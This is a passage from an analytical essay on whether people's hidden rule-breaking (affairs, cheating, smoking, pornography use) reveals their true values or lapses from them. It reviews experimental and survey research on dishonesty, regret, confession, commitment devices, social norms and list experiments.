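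Experiments on unobserved cheating usually do not ask participants what they think is right, but a 1997 study by Daniel Batson and colleagues did. Students assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one dull and the other with a chance to win raffle tickets. The researchers gave them a coin and said that most people think flipping it is the fairest way to decide. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed the coin, the chance of a result at least that favourable would have been about 1%. When asked afterwards, most of the students said that flipping a coin was the most moral way to decide.

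Some of the ten must have flipped the coin in private and ignored the result, or kept flipping until they got the one they wanted. This looks more like Martin's case than the die-roll study does, because most of the students professed a standard that at least some of them had just broken. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers had suggested the standard. They also asked about it only after the students had assigned the tasks, so the answers do not show what the students believed when they flipped the coin. A person who has taught marriage classes for years has had more time either to come to believe what he says or to stop believing it.

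### Impulse or plan

If rule-breaking is a lapse, people should cheat more when they act on impulse than when they have time to think. Experimenters have tried to make participants act on impulse by rushing them, giving them something else to remember, or tiring them beforehand. In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), Nils Köbis and colleagues combined 73 tests of whether this changes how many people lie, with 12,711 participants. When the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, pushing people towards intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.46, which would raise the proportion who lie from, say, 50% to about 59%. When lying hurt a particular person, they found no reliable effect.

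The first of these results fits the lapse reading, since a person who takes more when rushed may be held back by her principles when she has time. But Martin's wife is a particular person, and the studies involving a particular person were fewer and gave no clear answer. Köbis and colleagues also warn that results varied greatly between studies.

Whether dishonesty comes naturally may depend on the person. In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest* (2020), Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem scanned the brains of 40 people playing a game in which they could earn money by claiming to have spotted three differences between two pictures. Some pairs had fewer than three, so the researchers could identify false claims without the players knowing. Activity in brain areas associated with cognitive control was greater when people who often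 cheated were honest, and when people who were usually honest cheated.

Speer and colleagues conclude that people use self-control to depart from their usual behaviour, whether that is honesty or cheating. If so, a deliberate lie may be less typical of an honest person than an impulsive lie is of a habitual cheat. We could then not assume, as proponents of the lapse reading tend to, that self-control always serves a person's values. However, the study involved few people and small sums, and brain activity is only an indirect sign that someone is controlling an impulse. We also cannot tell from the study what the habitual cheats thought about cheating.

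The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argue in *A General Theory of Crime* (1990) that most crimes are easy, need little planning and offer a quick reward, so they attract people with low self-control. They expect the same people to smoke, drink heavily and have accidents. Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen tested the theory in 2000 by combining 21 studies, and found a correlation of more than 0.2 between low self-control and crime or similar behaviour. That makes low self-control one of the stronger known predictors, although a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The link was weaker in studies that followed people over time.

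This supports the claim that some offenders are impulsive, but the lapse reading also requires that they hold the value they broke. A man who punches strangers when drunk may have poor self-control and also see nothing wrong with punching them. Studies of self-control and crime would count him the same way as a man who is ashamed of it.

### Findings that failed

Some of the best-known evidence that people cheat against their own values has not held up. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved fewer matrices than students who had recalled ten books. They proposed that people cheat only as much as they can without damaging their view of themselves, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication whose main comparison included 4,674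 participants in 19 laboratories. Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more matrices than those who recalled books, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the original study, the commandments group had claimed 1.45 fewer.

A second well-known study claimed that people fill in a form more honestly when they sign it at the top, before they start, than when they sign it at the bottom. The researchers who ran it and two colleagues reported in 2020 that they could not replicate the result. The next year, three other researchers published evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of the original study's experiments, on the mileage drivers reported to an insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. Other retractions in this field followed in 2023. Gerlach and colleagues gathered their studies in January 2018, so they could not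 take any of this into account.

Research on ego depletion, the theory that exerting self-control uses up a limited resource, has also been hard to replicate. Earlier experiments suggested that people cheated more after a tiring task. If that were reliable, it would help to explain how a person can hold a value all day and break it in the evening. But a 2016 test of the general theory in 23 laboratories found almost no effect, and a 2021 test in 36 found very little. Neither measured cheating, so tiredness might still increase it. But their results are a reason to trust the meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues less, since some of its studies used depletion to make people rely on intuition.

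Moral commitments may still influence people even though one kind of reminder failed. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 versions of an honesty oath on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised the share of tax people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Unlike recalling the commandments, taking an oath involves making a promise. People who pay more after promising may have been reminded of a value they hold, or they may care little about tax but dislike breaking promises.

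### Offences that take months

Almost all of these experiments give someone a single chance to cheat, and the decision takes seconds. An affair, a second set of accounts or years of undeclared income requires a person to keep choosing the offence and keep hiding it. Someone with very poor self-control might be bad at hiding it, because he would forget which story he had told or leave his phone where others could read it.

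In a German study, *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime* (2006), Gerhard Blickle and colleagues compared 76 imprisoned white-collar offenders with 150 managers. The offenders had lower behavioural self-control, as Gottfredson and Hirschi would predict, but they were also more conscientious. Diligence may have helped them reach positions where they could commit fraud, and then keep the fraud going. However, all of these offenders had been caught, so the sample leaves out those who are best at concealment.

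The die-roll experiments also leave out accomplices. *Collaborative Dishonesty* is a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by people who could profit by lying together. Group members' behaviour was correlated over repeated rounds. Martin's colleague might suggest the next meeting, and he may find the affair harder to end than something he does alone. But two people who have to agree on a time and place also have more chances to reconsider.

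A long-running offence can begin on impulse. Someone in a hurry may fail to declare one cash payment, find that nothing happens, and then set up a system to hide such payments the next year. The experiments on time pressure might help explain the first omission, but not the system. The students who took part twice in Zurich may be a small-scale example of this change, since they lied more once they knew how the game worked.

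### From five francs to serious misconduct

Anonymous tasks with small stakes are useful because they remove many of the usual reasons for behaving well. A student who reports zero gives up money he could easily have had, which is hard to explain unless honesty matters to him or he still fears exposure. The results may also apply outside the laboratory. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in this kind of task were more likely to cheat elsewhere.

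We cannot judge one person from a correlation across many people. In the Zurich experiment, 35.0% of the students claimed the maximum of five francs, though only about 16.7% would have rolled a five. If everyone who rolled a five reported it truthfully, then nearly half of the students who claimed the maximum (16.7/35.0) were telling the truth, and calling any one of them a liar because of that claim would be wrong almost half the time.

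Honesty in a small matter is also weak evidence about a large one. A woman may refuse to lie for four dollars because it is not worth feeling like a cheat, and then hide £30,000 from the tax office because that sum would save her business. Conversely, a man who rounds up his expenses may be unable to imagine betraying his wife. Hertwig, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, says that dishonesty depends on how a person's character interacts with the situation. Experimenters cannot ethically reproduce all the features of serious offences, which involve victims the offender knows, temptations that last for months, and much worse consequences for confessing.

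Suppose that Martin took part in the die-roll experiment on the day he bought his second phone, rolled a six and reported it. He would have passed up five francs that he could have claimed without being caught, so fear of discovery is probably not the only thing that keeps him honest. But he could still be a free rider about marriage, a believer in fidelity who keeps failing, or a man who changed his mind about fidelity years ago.

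## Whether rule-breakers regret, confess or try to stop themselves

Suppose Martin's wife finds the second phone, and he tells her in tears that he is ashamed and never meant it to happen. Like Caplan's drunkard, he has good reason to sound sorry whether or not he is. Someone who first expresses remorse after being caught risks little, because he has little left to hide and may earn forgiveness.

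Now suppose that last month, when nobody suspected anything, Martin turned down a promotion that would have put him on his colleague's team. This would be a costly disavowal of the affair, since he gave up money and got no sympathy because nobody knew his reason. He may have worried that working together would give them away, but otherwise his refusal is hard to explain if he wanted the affair to continue.

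Some invented numbers illustrate how much more we learn from Martin's refusal than from his apology. Suppose he is as likely to be failing as to prefer the affair. If 95% of men who are failing apologise when their wives find out, and 90% of men who prefer their affairs do too, his apology raises the probability that he was failing from 50% to only 51%. If 20% of the failing men would give up a promotion in secret, but only 2% of the others would, his refusal raises the probability from 50% to 91%. Taking the promotion lowers it only to 45%, because most failing men would have taken it as well.

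Aristotle took regret as a sign of weakness of will, but to use it as a test, we would have to ask rule-breakers about it before they were caught.

### Regret among Ashley Madison users

For *No Remorse* (2023), Selterman, Joel and Dale surveyed users of Ashley Madison, a website for people who want to have affairs. They ran the survey in 2019 with help from the site's staff. They planned to question the same people twice, three months apart, but both questionnaires went to a larger pool of users by mistake, and only a few people answered both. This left three separate samples.

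| | First survey only | Second survey only | Both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 810 | 868 | 234 |
| Men | 684 | 780 | 204 |
| Average age | 51.5 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| Rated an affair they had had | not asked | 399 | 137 |
| Of those with affairs, said their partner did not know | not asked | 79% | 83% |

Participants who had had affairs generally found them highly satisfying, both sexually and emotionally, and generally disagreed with the statement "I regret having this affair". Most of their partners didn't know about the affair, so most participants had no angry spouse to feign remorse for.

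Participants also tended to say they loved their partners deeply, but about half were not having sex with them. Sexual dissatisfaction was the most common motive for wanting an affair, while anger and lack of love were among the least common. People who reported affairs were about as satisfied with their lives as those who did not.

These results fit the hidden-preference reading. The participants had looked for affairs, and those who found them enjoyed them and would apparently do the same again. They are more like Owen, who plans his evenings with a colleague and is glad of them, than like a man who goes home miserable.

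But they had also joined a website for affairs, which takes time and often money. Someone who sleeps with a friend after a party may feel differently. In an anonymous survey on sex and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), *Let's Talk about Sex… and ADHD*, poor impulse control and alcohol were among the most common reasons given for infidelity, especially by people with ADHD.

People who regret their affairs are also more likely to have left the site before researchers survey its users. Suppose 100 users have affairs and 50 of them regret it. If 40 of those 50 close their accounts, but only 10 of the other 50 do, researchers who survey the 50 remaining users will find that 10 of them, or 20%, regret their affairs, when the true figure for all 100 is 50%.

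Selterman and colleagues warn that their findings may apply more to men than to women. They had also planned to study participants' moral concerns, but dropped those measures because answers to questions about the same concern didn't agree closely enough. Even so, they conclude that personal ethics did not play a strong role in how people felt about their affairs. The low regret is consistent with this, but without a usable measure of moral concerns, we can't tell how many participants thought affairs were wrong.

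Some respondents may not have thought they were breaking a rule. Only 43–60% said they had agreed with their partners to be exclusive, although just 9–12% said they had an open relationship. The survey is good evidence that many people have secret affairs without regret, but it doesn't show how often this is true of people who condemn affairs, as Martin does.

The comparison over time is even weaker. Among people who answered both surveys, those who had affairs did not report a decline in their relationships. But with 234 participants, the researchers had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect.

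### How people talk themselves out of regret

A person may also feel no regret because he has found an excuse. In their 1957 paper *Techniques of Neutralization*, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most young offenders do not reject society's rules. Many feel guilty, admire honest people and think it is wrong to steal from certain people. They can break the rules because they have learned to make exceptions for themselves.

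Sykes and Matza described five ways of doing this, and Martin could use them all. He can deny responsibility by saying the affair just happened, or deny any harm because his wife doesn't know. He can say she is not a victim, since she has neglected him for years. He can condemn his critics by claiming that half of them have secrets of their own. Or he can appeal to a higher loyalty and say he couldn't abandon his colleague while her father was dying.

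Someone who saw nothing wrong with affairs would not need these excuses for his own peace of mind, so on Sykes and Matza's account, Martin's excuses are a sign that he still accepts the rule. But he might also need them to justify himself to other people, and a man who didn't care about fidelity could learn to make the same five excuses. Excuses he makes only to himself would be better evidence, but we would rarely hear them.

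Later research raised doubts about how committed offenders are to the rules. In 1970, the criminologist Michael Hindelang reported that young people who had committed various offences disapproved of them less than those who had not. They may already have been more tolerant, which made the offences easier to commit, or they may have become more tolerant afterwards to excuse what they had done.

The psychologist Judson Mills had found evidence for the second explanation in 1958. He asked schoolchildren how bad they thought cheating was, gave them a contest in which they could cheat, and asked again the next day. Those who had cheated tended to become more lenient, and those who had resisted tended to become stricter. A researcher who questioned the cheaters only afterwards might have concluded that they had never minded cheating much.

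People can also protect their opinion of themselves by forgetting. Ryan Carlson and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 3,190 people who divided money with someone else and later tried to remember how much they had given. On average, people remembered being more generous than they had been, even when they could earn money by remembering accurately. This happened mainly among those who had given less than they considered fair, whether their standard was high or low.

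People seem to have misremembered because they had fallen short of their own standard of fairness, which suggests they weren't simply boasting. In the same way, Martin might remember spending three evenings with his colleague in March when there were seven, and so regret the affair less. He would then feel less regret partly because he cares about fidelity. But if he keeps excusing himself for years, he may change his opinion of affairs and stop valuing fidelity.

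### Feeling addicted to what one condemns

Researchers have looked more closely at people who condemn their own pornography use. *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, by Grubbs, Perry and colleagues, sets out a model of why people come to think they have a problem with pornography. Some have lost control of how much they watch, while others experience "moral incongruence", a conflict between their behaviour and their beliefs. For example, a man who thinks pornography is always wrong may conclude that he is an addict even though he watches it only once a month.

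If the model is right, people's sense of being addicted should depend on how strongly they disapprove of pornography as well as on how much they watch. Grubbs and colleagues combined earlier studies to test this. Feeling that one has a problem had a correlation of 0.58 with moral incongruence and 0.27 with the amount watched. Moral incongruence alone would account for about 34% of the variation in that feeling, and use for about 7%. In one of the studies they review, students at a religious university felt more compulsive about pornography than students at a secular one, although they watched less.

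Among people who watch the same amount of pornography, those who disapprove of it more are also more likely to feel addicted. Grubbs, Exline and colleagues (2015), in *Transgression as Addiction*, found this in samples of 331 and 97 students. In a third sample of 208 adults, more religious people were more likely to feel addicted even after the researchers adjusted for use, self-control, neuroticism and the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Caplan claims that people talk about self-control problems to look better. The last adjustment gives some reason to think that these people were not merely making excuses to the researchers, though they could still have been making excuses to themselves.

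In a follow-up with 146 students and 211 adults, those who had disapproved more of their own use at the start reported more problems a year later. How much they had initially watched did not reliably predict those problems.

Part of the link may come from the questionnaire. Many of these studies used a scale that covers distress about pornography as well as compulsive use. Someone who thinks pornography is wrong will tend to be upset about watching it, so he could get a higher score without believing he has lost control. Disapproval also may not always come first. Grubbs, Kraus and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Incongruence and Compulsive Sexual Behavior*, followed a group that began with 850 people and found that changes in use, disapproval and self-reported compulsivity were related over a year.

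*A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues, *Journal of Behavioral Addictions*, 2026) was a much larger test, with answers from 66,994 people in 34 countries, about half of them women. The model fitted equally well across countries, genders and religious affiliations. People who watched more pornography reported more problems and were more likely to feel addicted, and this link was stronger among those who disapproved of it.

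However, the amount people watched had a moderate to strong link to problems here, stronger than in the earlier studies, while religiousness had only a weak link. Disapproval seems to magnify the effect of use rather than replace it. A man who says he can't stop may therefore be watching a great deal, judging himself harshly for watching a little, or both.

Suppose two men each watch pornography once a week. One thinks it is harmless and never wonders whether he could stop. The other thinks he should never watch it, has often promised himself he would give it up, and has just watched it again. He tells a friend, "I couldn't help it." Stopping would be no harder for him than for the first man, but he has broken his own rule. He may be expressing a moral judgement about what he did rather than describing a loss of control, and he may sincerely hold the value behind that judgement.

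Doctors make a similar distinction when diagnosing compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. According to *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, distress that comes only from moral or religious concerns is not enough for a diagnosis. Some people are so distressed by their sexual behaviour that they seek treatment even when its level is normal or low.

People can also make the opposite mistake and not consider themselves addicted when their symptoms meet the criteria. In *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement*, 4.8% of participants met symptom-based criteria and 3.1% considered themselves addicted, but many people in each group were not in the other.

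So if Martin says he couldn't help sleeping with his colleague, he may be describing how it feels to do something he condemns. We shouldn't infer that he was unable to refuse, or dismiss him as insincere once we learn that he could have.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of condemnation affects what people do. In the 2015 studies, religious students were less likely to admit to watching any pornography, but those who did watch it watched about as much as other users. Their beliefs may have stopped some of them from starting, and they may also have been less willing to admit to watching. Some analyses have found more pornography purchases or searches in religious areas than in others, though these could come from less religious residents.

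A researcher who studied this gap between belief and behaviour told PsyPost (2017) that people's religious beliefs tend to predict their judgements about the group better than they predict private conduct. A person may sincerely say that pornography is bad, in the sense that he wants his church to oppose it, but have made little effort to give it up himself. He would be closer to a free rider than to someone who keeps trying to stop and failing.

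Regret would help to distinguish rule-breaking that shows what people value from rule-breaking that shows where they fall short. Religion News Service's *Why porn's negative personal consequences are often really about religion* (2020) reports that the harms associated with pornography are much worse for people who seem to be violating their own values. That would be odd if they cared only about what other people did. But their distress could also come from fear of their church or from a spouse's anger. *Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence* (2025), which examined male users in two online samples, also challenges the assumption that men whose use conflicts with their religion are especially distressed or likely to seek treatment.

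### Confession and repayment

A man who confesses before anyone suspects him gives up the safety of his secret, so we would usually take his confession more seriously than an apology after exposure. But we also need to know whether he expected to be caught. After German authorities began buying stolen data on Swiss bank accounts, many tax evaders reported themselves. Under German law, a full and timely confession could spare them prosecution. Some may have felt guilty, but they had not confessed the year before, when the risk was lower.

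Confessions are also often incomplete. In *"I Cheated, but Only a Little"* (2014), Eyal Peer, Alessandro Acquisti and Shaul Shalvi let people cheat for money on a coin-tossing task and then gave them a chance to confess. Many admitted only part of what they had done, especially those who had cheated as much as possible. People expected others to believe a partial confession more readily than a denial, and they were right. But confessing partially made them feel worse than confessing everything or nothing would have, which they did not expect.

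If Martin tells his wife about "one stupid night", he may be trying to relieve his guilt without losing his marriage, or he may be admitting a small secret to stop her looking for a larger one. A value learner that counted this as a disavowal made at personal risk would credit him for part of his deception. It could give more weight to a confession that included facts his wife had no way of finding out.

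Unprompted repayment is less ambiguous, particularly when it is anonymous. The United States Treasury has a Conscience Fund for money that people send because they once cheated the government. It began in 1811 with an anonymous payment of $5, and by the late 1980s it had received more than $5 million. Someone who sends cash anonymously gains only relief, so he probably either accepts the rule he broke or fears punishment after death.

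The fund is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in federal tax that Americans fail to pay on time each year, so most people who cheat the government evidently never repay it this way. But as with Martin's promotion, we can learn less from a failure to repay than from a repayment. Someone may regret underpaying his tax but no longer have the money, or worry that a cheque would start an investigation.

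People sometimes make amends to someone other than the victim. Uri Gneezy, Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász (2014) found in *Conscience Accounting* that people who had just lied for money were more likely to give to charity than those who had told the truth, and that donations were less common after a delay. If guilt fades this quickly, a cheque sent to the victim the next morning may come from a passing feeling, while one sent ten years later suggests that the person still thinks he did wrong. Giving to charity also doesn't undo the lie. Martin could put £50 in the collection plate every Sunday for years without telling his colleague the truth.

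### Paying to stay honest

People who expect to do wrong can also try to prevent it, and under the theory of commitment we would expect this of someone who disowns his temptations. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) studied this in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, using online experiments in which 9,323 people acted as advisers.

Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. Advisers saw the result of one random draw from B and learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission.

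If the draw from B pays nothing, B is probably bad. Its chance of paying the client $2 falls to 50%, so it is worth $1.00 on average, compared with $1.20 for A. If the commission is for B, the adviser can earn 15 cents by recommending it, which costs the client an average of 20 cents.

All the advisers received both pieces of information, but they could choose the order. Those who looked at the draw first had to judge the products before they knew which recommendation would earn them a commission. Those who looked at the commission first could more easily tell themselves that one bad draw didn't mean much. Before letting advisers choose, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia assigned the order themselves and confirmed that advisers who saw the draw first gave more honest advice when their interests conflicted with the client's.

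When the choice was free, 45% of the general sample and 55% of a sample of people who said they worked in finance or law chose to see the draw first. When one order cost money, 30% of advisers were willing to pay to see the draw first and 41% were willing to pay to see the commission first.

Advisers who wanted to see the draw first also tended to behave more morally in a separate task, and were more likely to choose never to learn their commission. This suggests that they wanted help giving honest advice. The order also affected their recommendations. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia gave advisers the order they had chosen 75% of the time and the opposite order otherwise. Among those who got their choice and faced a conflict of interest, advisers who had asked to see the commission first were 19–20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had asked to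 see the draw first. There was no such gap among advisers who got the opposite order.

So people who wanted protection from temptation but didn't get it gave about as much self-serving advice as people who wanted room for excuses but didn't get it. Someone who saw only their recommendations would have missed the difference in what they wanted. We would expect Martin and Owen to differ in the same way, although a 15-cent commission is a much smaller temptation than an affair.

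The advisers who paid to see the commission first are harder to classify. They seem to have wanted both the money and a good opinion of themselves, like the people who avoided finding out what a stranger would receive. Someone who cared only about money could have taken the commission whatever they saw first, and someone determined to be honest wouldn't have wanted the excuse. When the researchers reduced what advisers could gain by fooling themselves, only 13% asked to see the commission first, so most of those who paid were probably not just curious.

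These experiments count against Caplan's view that there is little demand for self-control, since 30% of advisers would pay for it when it was cheap and private. But even where demand is low, we can't conclude that people endorse what they keep doing.

Some people are too optimistic to think they need a commitment device. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied gym members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month. The members went 4.3 times a month on average and so paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. The most natural explanation is that they overestimated how often they would go.

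Others refuse because they expect to fail even with help. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up. But smokers offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, so if the account helped only those who signed up, it helped about 27% of them to stop.

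Refusing the contract doesn't show that the other 89% were happy to smoke. Suppose that giving up would be worth £500 to a smoker, and that a contract with a £100 deposit would raise his chance of succeeding from 5% to 15%. The extra 10% chance of success is worth £50 to him, but an 85% chance of losing the deposit is an expected loss of £85. He therefore has good reason to refuse, even though he values giving up at five times the deposit.

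Martin might reason the same way about asking for a transfer to another office. He may think he would probably keep seeing his colleague anyway, and so lose a job he likes without ending the affair. He may therefore stay, even if he would give up the job at once to be sure of ending it.

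## What happens to hidden conduct when a norm or penalty is lifted

We learn little from Martin's refusal to ask for a transfer, because men with different values could have good reasons to refuse. We might learn more if the pressure on him disappeared. Suppose his church stopped treating adultery as a sin, and his wife told him she would be happy with an open marriage. He could then see his colleague openly, without a second phone.

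If he had been hiding his preference because of the norm, we would expect him to accept the offer, stop defending fidelity and feel no regret. If the affair was a lapse, we would expect him to still think that it is wrong for him. He might turn the offer down, or accept it one evening and wish the next morning that she had never made it.

An increase in the conduct after a penalty is lifted is not enough to show that people value it, because penalties also restrain people who agree with them. Paul belongs to the same church as Martin and has the same present bias, so he halves the value of anything that comes later. An evening with a colleague, which would start an affair, would be worth 10 to him at the time and do him 22 worth of harm the next day, including 5 from fear of the church. When the evening arrives, it is worth 10 − 11 = −1, and he stays at home. Once the church drops its rule,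 the later harm falls to 17, the evening is worth 10 − 8.5 = +1.5, and he goes. But a day ahead it is still worth 5 − 8.5 = −3.5, so he would prevent it if he could, and he has good reason to wish the church had kept its rule.

So we need to know what people think of their conduct once they can do it openly, and whether they still try to stop.

### Same-sex relationships

Until 1967, men in England could go to prison for having sex with each other. Many hid their relationships, and some of them married women or joined others in condemning homosexuality.

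Some of these men hated their desires and asked doctors to remove them, which is evidence that they were lapsing from their own values. In 2004, Glenn Smith, Annie Bartlett and Michael King published interviews with 29 people who had received such treatment in Britain, often with electric shocks. Some had chosen it over prison, but most had responded to a mixture of personal and social pressures. Going through this to get rid of a desire looks like a strong rejection of it, but many of those interviewed later found happiness in same-sex relationships.

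The 1967 law allowed sex in private between two men aged 21 or over in England and Wales. It removed a penalty, but the stigma faded much more slowly. As acceptance grew in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, more people lived openly. The share of American adults who told Gallup pollsters they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (LGBT) rose from 3.5% in 2012 to 9.3% in 2024. When the Pew Research Center surveyed LGBT Americans in 2013, only 7% called their orientation or identity a negative factor in their lives. If most of them had been falling short of their own standards, we would expect that figure to be much higher.

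However, Pew's respondents had already accepted the label. A man who is attracted to men but believes he should not act on it may not call himself gay, in which case Pew would have missed him. Some religious people remain celibate for this reason even where nobody would punish them. The lapse reading may be correct for them, although it would have been wrong for many others.

### Smoking

Adults can buy cigarettes legally in most countries, so they don't have to hide their smoking from the law. Most smokers still say they want to stop. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 68% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53% had tried in the past year, but only about 9% had recently succeeded. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2004) asked more than 8,000 smokers in four English-speaking countries whether they would start again if they had their lives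 over, and about 90% said they would not.

Smokers could be saying this to please the researchers. Smoking has become less respectable, and some smokers deny that they smoke. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared people's answers with independent records or tests, and reports that pregnant women and female soldiers understated how much they smoked. So smokers still face social pressure, even though smoking is legal.

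Smokers' behavior is more persuasive. About one in nine of those offered the Philippine savings account put their own money at risk to help them quit. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) also found that in the United States and Canada, people who were likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes were higher. A higher tax would make a smoker who simply preferred smoking worse off, but it might benefit one who wanted help quitting. Like Paul, that smoker could have reason to oppose easier access.

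Smoking would still cause cancer if everyone approved of it, so smokers have a reason to stop that doesn't depend on other people's opinions. Many gay men suffered mainly because of prison, blackmail and family rejection, and these reasons for stopping disappeared when laws and attitudes changed. We would want to know how much of Martin's misery would remain if nobody minded what he did.

### Giving in private and in public

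Experimenters can test the first half of this prediction by changing how acceptable people think an act is. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, did this with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They truthfully told half the participants that Hillary Clinton had won the county containing the city in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area.

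The researchers then offered each participant an extra dollar for letting the researchers donate a dollar to a group that campaigns to reduce immigration. To make the group's position clear, they quoted its founder's view that European-American culture needs a European-American majority. They promised half the participants that their choices would remain anonymous, and hinted to the rest that other local participants might see their names. The table shows how many agreed to the donation.

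| | Anonymous | Possibly public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

When participants thought Clinton had won, about a third of those who would have donated anonymously seem to have held back in public. When they thought Trump had won, public giving rose to about the level of private giving, which hardly changed. Participants told about Trump's victory also guessed that more local voters held anti-immigrant views, 50.1% on average compared with 42.6%. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the news made people who were already xenophobic more comfortable showing it, rather than making people more xenophobic.

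The online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream* reports a similar pattern around the election itself. In eight states that Trump was certain to win, 54% of participants agreed to the donation in private before the election, but only 34% did if a researcher might contact them about their answers. Among those who took part again in the week after his victory, the figures were 49% and 48%. This version had fewer participants, and the rise in public giving could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

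Accepting the offer earned people a dollar, so some of those who donated in private may have cared about the money and not about immigration. Nobody asked the donors whether they regretted donating. The experiments show that people did openly what they would otherwise have done in private, but not whether they approved of it.

In a further experiment, 1,830 self-identified Democrats divided $2 with someone who had made the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area they thought Trump had won than to other donors. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that such a donor might have been trying to please his neighbours. When one norm disappears, an opposite norm may replace it, and public conduct can then mislead in the other direction. If all Martin's friends had open marriages and thought jealousy was childish, we would learn less from his decision to accept one.

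### Husbands who misjudged their neighbours

People may also obey a norm that few of them support. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied this among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhoods and knew about half the others in their group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

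The researchers told half the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the men who learned the figure chose the service, compared with 23% of those who did not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, 6% of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% in the second. About 1% in the first group and 6% in the second had been to an interview. The study was too small to show whether more wives in the second group had found work.

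These men behaved strictly and hid a tolerant opinion, the opposite of Martin under the hidden-preference reading. Their case supports Kuran's theory, since many seem to have followed a norm because they thought their neighbours believed in it. But about two-thirds still took the gift card after learning that most of their neighbours agreed with them. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, and a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer his own wife to stay at home.

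Private support may also depend on the question. In a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found much the same underestimation of support for women's work, but very different patterns on questions about how that work affects families. Researchers who asked only about the right to work could mistake a mixed opinion for a hidden liberal one.

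### List experiments

Researchers can also look for hidden opinions by letting people answer without revealing what they think, most commonly through a list experiment.

Suppose researchers want to know how many married members of a large church have had an affair. They randomly divide the members into two groups and give the first group three statements:

- I own a bicycle.
- I have been to Scotland.
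- I drink tea every day.

Members report how many of these are true of them, but not which ones, and the average is 1.50. The second group sees the same list with a fourth statement, "I have had an affair while married", and its average is 1.68. Since the groups should otherwise be alike, the difference of 0.18 suggests that 18% of members have had an affair. If only 10% admit it when asked directly, the direct question underestimates the rate by 8 percentage points.

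An answer of "two" doesn't show whether a member has had an affair, but an answer of "four" does. The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It also doesn't help if they are deceiving themselves. Martin could leave the affair out of his count because he has persuaded himself that his marriage ended months ago.

The estimates are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that list experiments are typically about 14 times noisier than direct questions. With 1,000 people, a direct question usually comes closer to the truth unless it is biased by more than 5.6 percentage points (corrected from 5.5 in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*).

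### How much people misreport

Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments on topics that researchers expected people to misreport. The table shows some of their averages. A negative number means that fewer people admitted to something when asked directly than the list experiments suggested.

| Subject | Expected error | Average gap (percentage points) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Too few admit it | −8 | 19 |
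| Voting | Too many claim it | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | +4 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | −1 | 12 |
| Prejudice against gay people | Too few admit it | −1 | 16 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Too many claim it | +14 | 21 |

The gaps for voting and for all three kinds of prejudice could be due to chance. Averaged across all topics, people understated the things researchers expected them to hide by 3.5 points and overstated the things they were expected to claim by about 12. Blair and colleagues were surprised that people seemed to be honest about their prejudices, but they warn that list experiments can easily miss moderate gaps. Averages may also obscure differences between groups, since people may conceal racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others.

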